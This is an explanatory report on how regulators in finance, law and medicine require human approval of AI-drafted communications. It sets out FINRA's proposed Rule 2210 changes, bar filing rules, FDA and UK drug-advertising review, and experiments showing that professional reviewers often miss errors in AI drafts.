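8. Any history of problems with the firm's or its representatives' communications, as found in reviews by the firm or a regulator.

Because the draft uses "should" for these factors and "must" for the training duties, a firm that ignored a factor would not automatically break the rule, though it would need a good explanation. The factors have no weights, and it is unclear whether some of them count for or against prior approval. Tailoring might make a text riskier, because a message written around one client's savings can amount to a recommendation. But a firm could also argue that a tailored message is closer to correspondence, which needs no prior approval today. Tailoring is probably the most important factor for a model that personalizes every email. The list does not include the number of readers, unless "method of distribution" covers it.

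#### FINRA's reasons

The required level of supervision depends on a text's reach and purpose. FINRA bases its argument about AI on reports from member firms that, with a chatbot, they may know neither in advance. FINRA adds that the potential speed and volume of AI-generated text worsen this problem. Some commenters also told FINRA that approval of every text does not suit firms' extensive use of AI to review and approve communications.

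The notice contains no estimate of how much retail material AI now generates. FINRA asked firms to describe how they use AI to write, review and approve communications, so it was still gathering this evidence when it made the proposal.

The draft still requires procedures for review by a registered principal, so a model could not take the principal's place. But FINRA says that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. For categories that a firm rated as low risk, a reviewing model could be the only check on the drafting model's output before it reaches the client.

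#### What would stay the same

The general content standards would not change, and firms would remain responsible for every text, whether a person or software wrote it. A principal would still have to review retail research reports before use. The recordkeeping paragraph would also stay the same, so firms would still have to record who prepared or distributed each text that no principal approved in advance.

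FINRA would still require a principal to approve a text before the firm files it, which greatly reduces the proposal's effect on our broker-dealer with 10,000 differently worded emails about a fund. If the mailing is retail communication, the firm must file it within ten business days of first use because it promotes a specific registered fund. Under the proposal, the firm could send the emails before a principal approved them, but the principal would still have to approve them by the filing deadline. The exclusion for texts reused without material change might spare the principal some of this work, if FINRA accepted it for a mailing in which every wording differs.

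The rules for social media would be looser. Today, posts on an interactive forum are excluded from filing. FINRA proposes to delete the word "interactive" from that exclusion, so a static post that promotes a fund would apparently not need filing either. The rule that a principal must approve a text before filing would then not apply. If the firm's procedures allowed it, the post could reach the public without any principal reading it.

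#### Other changes in the proposal

FINRA would count a new firm's year of advance filing from its first filing instead of from the day it became a member. About 60% of the firms that filed in their first year waited at least 91 business days before doing so, which used up much of the period when FINRA was meant to be checking their advertising. Fund companies would file their own performance rankings within ten business days after first use instead of in advance.

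The notice would also remove several specific requirements for recommendations. At present, a retail communication that recommends a security must have a reasonable basis and disclose certain conflicts, such as a financial interest held by someone who helped prepare it. FINRA would replace these provisions with a ban on references to past recommendations that are not fair and balanced. It would rely on the general standards for conflicts, while the SEC's Regulation Best Interest would continue to cover recommendations to retail customers. FINRA's statement that the substantive content standards would not change is true of the general standards, but a firm checking AI drafts would lose a specific list of disclosures to test for.

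### Ten thousand texts at five minutes each

Suppose a principal spends five minutes on each email, which is enough time to check a return and a withdrawal fee against the fund's documents, unlike the two minutes assumed earlier. A model could write all 10,000 emails in an afternoon, but reviewing them would take about 833 hours. One principal working 40 hours a week would need almost 21 weeks. The firm would need 11 principals doing nothing else to approve the mailing within the ten business days allowed for filing.

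Now suppose the firm uses risk-based procedures and filing is not an issue, perhaps because the emails promote the firm's own accounts and not a fund. A program sends a principal every email that contains a performance figure or a comparison. If those are a tenth of the total, reading them takes 83 hours. Reading 300 of the remaining 9,000 takes another 25, for a total of about 108 hours, or 13% of the time needed to read every email.

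The drawback is that 8,700 clients receive an email that no principal has read. The saving also depends on the sorting program. If it misses 5% of the emails with performance figures, about 50 of those emails go into the group that the firm only samples.

The 833 hours result from letting the model word every claim afresh for each client. If a principal instead approved 20 standard paragraphs and the model chose among them, reading them would take less than two hours, plus some time to check that the combinations were fair. Firms that say prior approval is impossible at this volume should therefore explain how clients benefit from 10,000 different wordings of the same fee.

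### What the figures for 2023 to 2025 show

FINRA published data on the retail communications its members had to file in those three years. The 593 firms that filed averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight. A small number of firms therefore account for most of the volume and would gain most from lighter review.

| Filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
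| Part of these: firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Part of these: funds' own rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

These figures do not separate AI-drafted texts from the rest, so they cannot show whether models make more or fewer mistakes than people. "Noncompliant" covers everything from a misleading promise to a technical error. The data also exclude voluntary filings and material that firms do not have to file, including most forum posts.

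The 24% noncompliance rate for advance filings reflects the share of new firms more than the effect of filing in advance. First-year firms produced 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings in that group, and the rate among the other 3,206 advance filings was only about 6%. This affects FINRA's argument that funds' own rankings are relatively safe because their 13% rate is well below 24%. If FINRA moved the rankings to filing after use, they would join ordinary fund material, which had a rate of about 10%. The rankings' rate is slightly higher than that, but the gap is too small to settle whether they should be moved.

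Since a principal must approve a text before the firm files it, these are rates of failure after approval. Around 17,000 of the texts filed after first use had faults that a principal had missed or accepted. A critic of prior approval can say that a check with this many misses isn't worthwhile. A defender can reply that nobody knows how bad the texts were before the principals read them. Approval would be doing a great deal of good if principals had corrected or rejected 40% of the original drafts, but very little if the figure were 1%.

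FINRA has not published this number, the one that would help most. Many firms could supply it from the systems they use to route drafts for approval. If firms also recorded whether a model wrote each draft, FINRA could directly compare AI-drafted texts with others for the first time.

### The arguments in the comment letters

The comment period for the notice closed on 11 September 2026. Mannello, who supervises advertising review at the brokerage group Osaic, argues in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the current rule often requires the same review for texts that pose very different risks. Approving harmless reminders leaves principals less time for complex products. The trade association SIFMA (2025) had already asked FINRA to modernize Rule 2210 for new technology.

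*Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* also supports the change, and points out that brokers and third parties can now create far more content than a firm's advertising reviewers can handle. But a firm can keep every text and still review very few. Collins asks how FINRA would judge the new procedures, and whether a firm must read each AI-generated text to work out how risky it is or can rely on a documented sampling method. The notice doesn't specify which, and if FINRA required firms to read every text, they would save almost nothing.

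The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT), which issues professional credentials, focuses on the second factor, the preparer's qualifications. ICFDT (2026) argues that firms will copy this factor into their manuals and then ignore it because they cannot prove to an examiner that they applied it. For machine-generated text, it wants FINRA to apply the factor to whoever validated the output or supervised the validation, and to have firms record that person's name. ICFDT admits that it would benefit if FINRA gave weight to credentials, but its point about AI is sound. A model has no qualifications to assess, and the employee who typed the prompt may have had little influence on the final text. Naming the validator would also help with the recordkeeping problem when nobody has "prepared" a chatbot's answer.

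State regulators and investors' lawyers have been more skeptical of FINRA's modernization program, and their letters on related proposals contain much of the case for keeping approval. In response to FINRA's 2025 questions about modern workplaces, NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, warned about firms that adopt technology without fully understanding, vetting and testing it, and noted that AI systems can hallucinate false or misleading information (NASAA 2025). Under the July 2026 proposal, such a firm would also decide which AI-drafted texts a principal should read.

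PIABA (2025), a bar association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, raised a related objection when FINRA asked about office inspections. It doubted that remote surveillance and technology could replace direct supervision. Inspecting an office differs from approving an advertisement, so the argument only partly applies here. It applies best to surveillance after use, which can detect a misleading email that clients have received but can't stop them from acting on it.

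Prior approval is also easier to enforce. If a firm sends a retail communication today without a principal's approval, FINRA only has to show that the approval is missing and that no exemption applies. Under the proposal, FINRA would often have to show that the firm's whole procedure was not reasonably designed, and the firm could defend itself with its risk assessment, training records and good intentions. Supporters of the proposal can fairly answer that violations of the present rule are easy to prove partly because the rule tests for a signature, which a principal can give without reading carefully.

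On balance, the case for dropping the requirement to approve every retail text is strong for low-risk material, such as service messages that mention a product in passing, but weak for texts that recommend a specific investment or show its performance. Those texts can cost a client money before anyone corrects them, and FINRA expects firms to review them more rigorously. FINRA could require approval before use only for these texts, which would let firms set their own procedures for the rest and give examiners a clear rule where the risk is highest.

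### Developments since September 2026

FINRA appears not to have taken a formal next step on the proposal by early December 2026. To change the rule, it would have to file with the SEC, which would normally invite its own round of comments before deciding. Prior approval is therefore still required, and probably will be for much of 2027.

A separate change to Rule 2210 makes approval before use more important. The rule has long banned projections of investment performance, with three exceptions, such as price targets in research reports. On 15 October 2026, the SEC approved a fourth, which will allow brokers to communicate projected performance and target returns, according to *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed, who writes an investor newsletter, calls the change "half right and half sloppy" and notes that the final version lacks three express safeguards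 from an earlier draft. FINRA will probably need to revise its published answer that firms cannot advertise a target return on a private investment to retail investors.

NASAA (2026) had opposed the change, saying it could not support projections for retail investors without better protections in the rule's text. PIABA also objected, arguing that projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances. The new exception brings brokers closer to the SEC's regime for advisers, but a securities lawyer warns in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) that the two are not identical. A company that is both a broker and an adviser can't assume that a target return its model wrote for an advisory brochure is acceptable in a brokerage email.

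For now, a principal must approve that email if it is a retail communication that promotes the investment. If FINRA adopted its July proposal as drafted, the firm's procedures would determine whether the email needs approval. The sixth risk factor refers to "performance data", and a firm could argue that a target is not data, because the performance has not happened yet. FINRA could close this gap by adding "projections" to the list.

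## Approval before use in legal and medical advertising

A US law firm or drug company can usually publish an advertisement without the kind of approval FINRA requires from a principal. Some states require lawyers to send their advertisements to the state bar, before or after use. Drug companies must send theirs to the FDA, usually when the advertisements first appear. The nearest equivalent to a principal's approval is in the United Kingdom, where the drug industry's code requires a named doctor or pharmacist to certify each promotional piece.

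### New York drops its approval rule

Until June 2026, New York had a weaker version of FINRA's requirement. Rule 7.1(k) of its conduct rules, in the 2007 text from the New York State Unified Court System, required the lawyer or law firm to approve every advertisement in advance and keep a copy for at least three years after it first appeared, or one year for online advertisements. The firm also had to save a copy of its website at launch, after any major redesign and at least every 90 days. The approver needed no special qualification, and the rule required no review by anyone outside the firm.

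The *Joint Order of the Departments of the New York State Supreme Court* (New York State Supreme Court, Appellate Division, 2026) deleted all of Rule 7.1, effective 1 June 2026. The much shorter replacement bans false or misleading communications about a lawyer or the lawyer's services, and requires each communication to name at least one lawyer or firm responsible for its content. Gross (2026), in *The Amendments to the Advertising Rules*, traces the change to the American Bar Association's reasons for simplifying its own rules in 2018: more lawyers were practising across state lines, contradictory state rules hindered online marketing, and court decisions had cast doubt on whether the detailed rules were lawful.

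A New York firm that uses a model to write its web pages therefore no longer breaks an advertising rule merely because no lawyer read them first. Lawyers must still make reasonable efforts to supervise staff and outside services, but this general duty doesn't require them to sign off on each page. New York has also dropped its requirements that claims likely to create expectations about results have factual support and carry the warning "Prior results do not guarantee a similar outcome". Gross suggests that lawyers may still want to use the warning.

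The new rule is stricter in one respect because it covers communications to existing clients, which the old rule exempted. An AI-drafted promotional newsletter to current clients now has to meet the same standard as a billboard.

Andrus (2026), in *Understanding Changes to New York State Lawyer Advertising Rules*, quotes a lawyer who teaches the new rules as saying that they make it much easier to "market aggressively without fear". A firm that puts an invented success rate on its website is still at risk, because the page is a false communication as soon as it is posted. The firm may also find it harder to defend itself, since it no longer has to keep copies. If a model rewrites the page every few weeks and nobody saves the versions, the firm can't easily prove what a complaining client read.

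### Filing with the bar in Florida and Texas

Florida and Texas both require lawyers to file advertisements with the state bar, but at different times.

| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | At least 20 days before first use | Within 10 days after first use |
| Review before use | The bar has 15 days to respond | Optional, if the lawyer files at least 30 days before use |
| Fee | Set by the bar ($150 until July 2025) | $100 |
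| The firm's own website | Exempt | Only the homepage may need filing |
| Letters to many people | One copy if the letters are identical | A sample of each form letter |

Under Florida's conduct rules (The Florida Bar, 2026), if the bar doesn't respond to a filed advertisement within 15 days, the lawyer can run it without risking discipline until the bar objects. The lawyer must keep a copy for three years after last use, with a record of when and where it ran. *Rule 4-7.19 Evaluation of Advertisements* (The Florida Bar, 2025) exempts from filing, among other things, messages sent only to current or former clients and written communications that a prospective client has requested. A law firm's chatbot probably needs no filing in Florida, because it is on the firm's website and answers visitors' questions.

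Texas lawyers can ask for approval of an advertisement before using it. Under Rule 7.04, as reproduced in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct*, a finding that the advertisement complies binds the disciplinary authorities if the lawyer described it fairly and accurately, but a finding that it doesn't comply is not binding. A lawyer who skips a required filing can face a $250 fine and a $100 review fee, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Advertising Review*.

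These rules are easy to get wrong. In the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2025* (2025), only 51 of 279 respondents correctly identified which parts of a law firm's website need filing. The rules also change, so a firm that advertises in several states can't rely on last year's checklist. Alabama, for example, overhauled its advertising rules effective January 2026, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Your Guide to Alabama's Updated Lawyer Advertising Rules*.

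#### The page with the invented success rate

Florida exempts law firm websites from filing, so the bar would not see a firm's page before the public did. The content rules still apply. The Florida Bar's *R. Regul. Fl. Bar 4-7.13* prohibits material statements that are factually inaccurate and references to past results that are not objectively verifiable. A lawyer whose website violates the rules on potentially misleading or unduly manipulative advertising (4-7.14 and 4-7.15) faces discipline only after the bar has sent a notice and 15 days have passed. The grace period provision doesn't mention Rule 4-7.13, so a firm that publishes an invented figure shouldn't expect to benefit from it.

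Filing would not help much either. If the firm put the same success rate on a billboard and filed the design 20 days in advance, the bar would check only whether the advertisement complies on its face, which would not reveal that the 94% was invented. The bar could ask for evidence, but if it didn't, its clearance would not protect the firm, because the rule excludes misrepresentations that are not apparent from the face of the advertisement. Filing an advertisement that contains such a misrepresentation is itself a ground for discipline.

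Bar review has a serious weakness as a check on AI drafts. A reviewer who sees only the finished text can spot a promise of victory, which a model may well write, but spotting a plausible number that the model made up requires access to the firm's case records.

Texas exempts everything on a law firm's website except the homepage from its filing rule, but the exemptions apply "unless they fail to comply" with the content rules, as the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month June 2025* (2025) explains. Read literally, this condition removes the exemption from a page with a false success rate, so the firm has broken the filing rule as well as the rule against misleading claims. This could happen to a firm that had no reason to file because it didn't know the figure was invented.

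In both states, the lawyer's review matters more than the filing. Florida's Rule 4-5.3 requires a lawyer to review the work product of paralegals and legal assistants and take responsibility for it. A lawyer should therefore read any page an assistant produced with a model, even if the website exemption applies. The official comment lists generative AI among the outside services that lawyers may use if they make reasonable efforts to keep the work compatible with their professional duties. Other states are still writing such provisions. *Public Comment Sought on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that California's bar asked for comments in June on AI amendments to several rules, including those on competence and supervision.

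### Drug advertising in the United States

Under federal law, FDA regulations may not require prior approval of a drug advertisement's content, except in extraordinary circumstances. The main check before use is therefore one that companies impose on themselves, usually called medical, legal and regulatory review. A medical reviewer compares each claim with the trial results. A lawyer looks for statements that could lead to a lawsuit or an enforcement action, and a regulatory specialist compares the text with the drug's FDA-approved labeling and prepares the submission to the agency.

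Suppose a company asks a model to write a magazine advertisement for a drug whose labeling warns of serious liver injury. The model writes that "some patients had changes in liver tests". This is true, and the company can cite a trial for it, but the advertisement doesn't mention the injury. A reviewer would catch the omission by checking the draft for each serious risk in the labeling, but not by checking only that every sentence has a reference.

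The full warning may appear in the summary of risks that a printed drug advertisement must include, but under FDA regulations, accurate risk information in one part of an advertisement does not correct misleading information in another.

If the reviewers miss the problem, the company submits the advertisement to the FDA on Form 2253 at the time of first publication, together with the current labeling. The form records the type of material, the date of first use and a responsible official's signature. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply, so readers can see the advertisement as soon as the FDA has it. If the agency's reviewers object, they send a letter afterwards.

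The FDA sees material earlier in a few cases:

- **Accelerated approval.** The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition early, on evidence such as shrinking tumors that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then submit, before approval, the promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days. It must submit later material at least 30 days before first use.
- **Newly discovered dangers.** If a company fails to publicize new evidence that its drug may cause deaths or serious harm, the FDA can require approval of its advertisements.
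- **Television.** The FDA has statutory power to require a company to submit a television advertisement up to 45 days before it airs. If the advertisement would be misleading without a particular serious risk from the labeling, the FDA can order the company to add it.

Companies can also voluntarily send drafts to the FDA for comment. If the drug with the liver warning had accelerated approval, the FDA would have the text a month before any reader did. Its staff could object during that time, but a company can't treat their silence as approval.

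In September 2025, after several years with few enforcement letters, the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters to drug companies about misleading advertising. The agency said it was already using AI tools to monitor and review drug advertisements. Advertisements that overworked reviewers would once have skipped may now get some scrutiny, though still after publication.

The Form 2253 requirement does not specify who or what must carry out a company's internal review, so a US company could legally have a model compare drafts with the labeling, though the company would remain fully responsible for the result. The model is likely to be most useful for finding omissions, provided the company gives it the complete labeling and asks which serious risks the draft leaves out. If asked only whether the draft's statements are accurate, the model could correctly answer that the liver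 sentence is accurate without mentioning the missing risks.

### Certification in the United Kingdom

The UK forbids companies to advertise prescription-only medicines to the public, so they can aim these advertisements only at health professionals. The 2024 code of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the trade body for drug companies, also bars companies from issuing promotional material until one qualified person has certified its final form (ABPI, 2024). The signatory must be a registered doctor or a UK-registered pharmacist, or a dentist if the product is only for dental use. The company must name its signatories in advance to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, and to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which administers the code.

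The signatory certifies that they believe the material complies with the advertising regulations and the code, is not inconsistent with the drug's marketing authorization, and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. The company must have the material recertified at least every two years while it is in use. The company keeps the certificate, the certified text and details of the audience for at least three years after final use.

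The code requires claims about adverse reactions to reflect the available evidence. A company may not call a drug "safe" without qualification or state a relative risk without the absolute one. If a drug reduces strokes from 2 in 100 patients to 1 in 100, a model may well write that it "halves the risk of stroke", which is accurate but breaks the code unless the underlying figures also appear. The liver sentence would probably break the code's rule against misleading by implication or undue emphasis.

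The code also says that the person who certifies material must not be the one responsible for developing it. This rule is easy to apply when an agency writes the copy, but less clear when a company doctor types a detailed prompt, gets a finished brochure from a model and then certifies it. The doctor wrote none of the sentences but chose the claims, the audience and the emphasis. A sensible reading is that whoever wrote the prompt developed the material, so someone else should certify it.

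In its June 2025 guidance on using AI to help review promotional material, the PMCPA says that requirements such as certification "cannot be fulfilled solely by the use of AI" (PMCPA, 2025). A company can use a model to find problems before the signatory sees the text, but the signatory still has to examine the final form. If someone complains about material in which AI played a part, the PMCPA's panel may take the company's AI processes and governance into account. The guidance doesn't specify whether good governance would reduce the penalty or only avoid increasing it.

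UK advertisers in general have more freedom. The Advertising Association's voluntary *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) recommends that people review outputs in proportion to the risk. The drug code requires certification for promotional material regardless of risk, and even for promotional aids, which it doesn't regard as strictly promotional material.

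### Doctors' and clinics' own advertising

US doctors generally don't have to file advertisements for their practices or get them approved before use. Medical boards and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, step in afterwards. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for a claim before making it. For health claims, that generally means reliable scientific evidence, which a clinic still needs when an AI-drafted claim sounds like a journal article.

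Testimonials are a particular risk. A clinic that asks a model for a complete web page may get three glowing quotations from patients who don't exist, intended as placeholders. An FTC rule in force since October 2024, written with AI-generated reviews in mind, prohibits businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the person exists. A practice manager who publishes the page without replacing the quotations risks violating that rule, and no regulator would have caught the error beforehand.

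UK law prohibits cosmetic clinics from advertising Botox to the public because it is a prescription-only medicine. A model asked to describe a clinic's wrinkle treatments would very likely name Botox, so its draft could break the law even if every statement in it were true.

In a small practice, the doctor who writes the prompt is often the only person who reads the output. The UK drug code prohibits this for drug companies, but US medical boards and the FTC do not require a second reader. Evidence on how well people catch errors in AI drafts is therefore especially relevant to doctors who review their drafts alone.

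### One approval, many versions

Florida has already had to deal with advertisements that exist in thousands of versions, because of the way search engines sell space. A lawyer supplies some headlines and descriptions, and the search engine's software combines them differently for different viewers, favoring combinations that have done well. Chinaris (2025), in *Comments of Bar Member Timothy P. Chinaris*, a filing with the Florida Supreme Court, describes a campaign that used 3 of 15 headlines and 2 of 5 descriptions at a time. Counting each order separately, the number of possible advertisements is

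(15 × 14 × 13) × (5 × 4) = 54,600

Under the bar's rules, each arrangement is a separate advertisement. Filing them all at the $150 fee then in force would have cost more than $8 million, but the advertiser paid the fee only once. The count is a little inflated, since reordering the same five pieces rarely changes an advertisement's meaning. Ignoring order leaves 4,550 combinations, which would still have cost $682,500 to file.

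The Florida Bar (2025) concedes the problem. It received about 20 such campaigns in a year, and none came with the fees for every version. It asked the court to exempt search advertisements that contain only text or a short list of approved images, such as a gavel or the scales of justice. Chinaris wants the court to exempt all search advertisements, as it did with law firm websites in 1999. He points out that bar staff couldn't review so many versions in 15 days.

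Filing rules have also faced constitutional challenges. A federal appeals court upheld Florida's 20-day rule in 2010 because the burden was reasonable. In 2009, a federal court in Louisiana struck down a filing fee for internet advertisements, partly because each of many short variations needed its own filing. An appeals court later reversed that judgment in part, but the Louisiana court's reasoning suggests that a filing rule becomes harder to defend as the number of versions rises.

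The bar gives generative AI as a reason for keeping prior review of images, audio and video. It says experience shows that the technology commonly produces deceptive content, but the seven cases it cites all concern citations in court papers, not images or advertisements. They are evidence that models invent text, yet the bar proposes to exempt text from prior review. Its proposal is easier to justify on the practical ground that 54,600 advertisements are too many to read.

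The court had apparently not decided the case by mid-May 2026. The case does not appear in the FSU Law Library's *Florida Supreme Court — SC2025 Cases*, whose latest entry is dated 14 May. A careful Florida lawyer would check for a ruling before relying on the exemption.

Letters raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a Texas firm sends one form letter to 300 accident victims, it files a sample and pays $100. If a model writes each victim a different letter, the firm can't be sure that they count as "the same form letter", and filing all 300 separately would cost $30,000. In Florida the firm would have to file and keep every version, because a single copy is enough only for identical letters. Florida also bans letters about an accident for 30 days after it, a restriction that New York abolished in June.

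The FDA's filing requirement has no general exception for near-copies, so different promotional texts need separate submissions. The agency was more flexible about live conversation in a January 2014 draft guidance, which suggested that companies using open websites with real-time interaction submit a monthly list of the sites instead of a copy of every exchange. A company's chatbot for patients probably would not qualify, because the guidance was written for social media and chatbot conversations are private.

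The UK's ABPI code has the most practical rule. For dynamic content such as a website, each item must comply with the code by itself and the signatory must consider where it will appear, but not every combination needs a certificate. Under this rule, a reviewer of the Florida campaign would read 20 pieces instead of 54,600 advertisements.

Approving each piece separately works as long as the pieces don't mislead in combination. "Hurt at work?" is harmless, and "We won nine of our last ten trials" may be true, but together they mislead if all ten trials were about traffic accidents. A reviewer could check every pair for this problem. Twenty pieces make 190 pairs, which would take a little over three hours at a minute each, compared with 910 hours for all 54,600 versions. Checking pairs would miss problems that appear only when three pieces are combined, but those should be much rarer.

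An approved template also goes out of date. In Florida, a lawyer must refile if changed circumstances, such as a drop in the firm's actual success rate, raise a substantial possibility that the advertisement has become false or misleading. Texas requires a new filing and fee when a lawyer substantively changes an advertisement approved under its older rules. In the UK, if anyone amends an advertisement after certification, the signatory has not certified its final form. If the FDA adds a warning to a drug's labeling, the company has to recheck every paragraph in its library that mentions the drug's risks. A company that let a model write each advertisement separately would have far more text to find and correct.

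Under the UK code, nobody can certify promotional answers in advance if a model composes each one from scratch, because the final form doesn't exist until a doctor has asked a question. A company that wanted a promotional chatbot would have to limit it to choosing among certified answers. The company could pass other questions to its medical information staff. A qualified person must examine their written replies to unsolicited enquiries, but the replies don't need certification.

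## Whether human reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

A broker's principal, a UK drug company's signatory and a doctor answering a patient all read an AI draft and decide whether to use it. Regulators mostly assume that this review catches errors. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it catches some of them, and that trained professionals can miss most of the errors in a draft that reads well.

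### Human review and a click of approval

Human review means that a person reads an output and can change or reject it. An effective reviewer needs time to check each claim, enough knowledge to recognize a wrong one, access to the documents the draft should match, and real authority to reject it. For example, a principal checking an email about a fund needs a few minutes, an understanding of withdrawal fees, the current fee table, and a sales manager who will accept a rejection on the day of the mailing.

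A click of approval doesn't prove that the reviewer caught the draft's errors, even if the firm's log records it as a review. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes a similar point about New York's courts, whose policy on AI in filings took effect in June 2026. Under a model rule that judges may adopt, lawyers must "carefully review" AI-assisted filings and certify by signing that they did. Williams argues that this certification establishes who is responsible but can't show that the review was effective, because nobody has measured how easy these tools' errors are to detect in legal work.

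The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU AI Act define human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval without engaging with the substance don't qualify. Reviewers need time and source documents to check facts, though the definition mentions neither.

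### Laws that waive a notice after review

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review. When health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information, they must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). These duties do not apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the communication (California Health and Safety Code, *Section § 1339.75*). The Medical Board of California (2024) noted that legislators added this exemption by amendment.

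Morgan Lewis explains in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) that review must happen before a message is sent, and that the law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who violate the law.

The statute doesn't define "read and reviewed". The reader must be licensed but need not spend any particular amount of time, be the patient's own doctor, or have opened the patient's chart. A doctor who skims a drafted reply about blood pressure tablets can plausibly send it without a notice.

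Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It requires organizations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The wording in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

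The European Commission interprets editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and wants the responsible person's or company's contact details to be easy to find. If a model changes the substance of a text after sign-off, the labeling exception no longer applies. For example, if a fund manager's staff approve an article and then ask a model to rewrite the conclusion, the fund manager has to review the article again or label it.

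The duty covers less professional writing than one might expect. The Commission excludes private correspondence, advice to a client, and chatbot answers that only the user can see, so a doctor's reply to a patient needs no label under this provision. It also excludes ordinary advertising copy, so a law firm's page about its own success rate probably needs no label either, though an article on the same website about a new tenancy law probably does. A clinic's promotional page may also need one, since the advertising exclusion doesn't extend to health claims. The 10,000 fund emails are harder to classify because they are business correspondence, but their 10,000 unrelated readers closely resemble a public audience.

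Both laws allow an organization to omit a notice if someone has reviewed the text. If the reviewer misses an error, the reader receives the faulty text without a warning.

### Doctors answering patients

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how doctors review AI drafts. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them.

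On average, the 20 doctors missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each draft, and only one doctor corrected all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

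Those figures imply that, for each faulty draft, at least four doctors edited it but left the error in. A hospital that tracks only how often doctors send drafts unchanged would count these edits as a good sign.

The study included twenty doctors and four errors, too few for a precise estimate. The doctors were not answering real patients, which may have made them less careful than usual. They all worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes unaided. Still, the errors were serious, the doctors were qualified, and 90% of them said they trusted the tool.

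Clinicians discard many drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) analyzed audit logs for 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. An unused draft can't harm a patient, but the professionals presumably used the drafts that looked right, and the faulty drafts that Biro's doctors sent also looked right to them.

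### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

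Training doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

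In a trial of AI advice, doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those who received some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups saw sound advice in three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from the other three, the gap on those was about 28 points. The doctors were reviewing recommendations rather than finished letters. Developers have since released much stronger models, but the trial tested the doctors' judgment more than the model's.

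Reviewers also can't easily tell when they have missed an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants were often very confident in work whose defects they had missed. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A principal's statement that an email looked fine is therefore weak evidence that it was fine.

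### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People who expect few faults miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and researchers have observed it in radiology and airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. When nearly everything in a queue is sound, reviewers come to assume that the next item is too, and they need stronger evidence to decide otherwise.

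Adding reviewers may not help. Epping and colleagues also took the majority view of seven students on each image. At 10% prevalence, the majority missed slightly more cancerous cells than the average individual did. If each person is more likely than not to miss something, a majority of them is even more likely to miss it. The same would apply to two principals who both expect the emails to be fine, although the size of the effect may differ because reading an email is quite different from sorting images.

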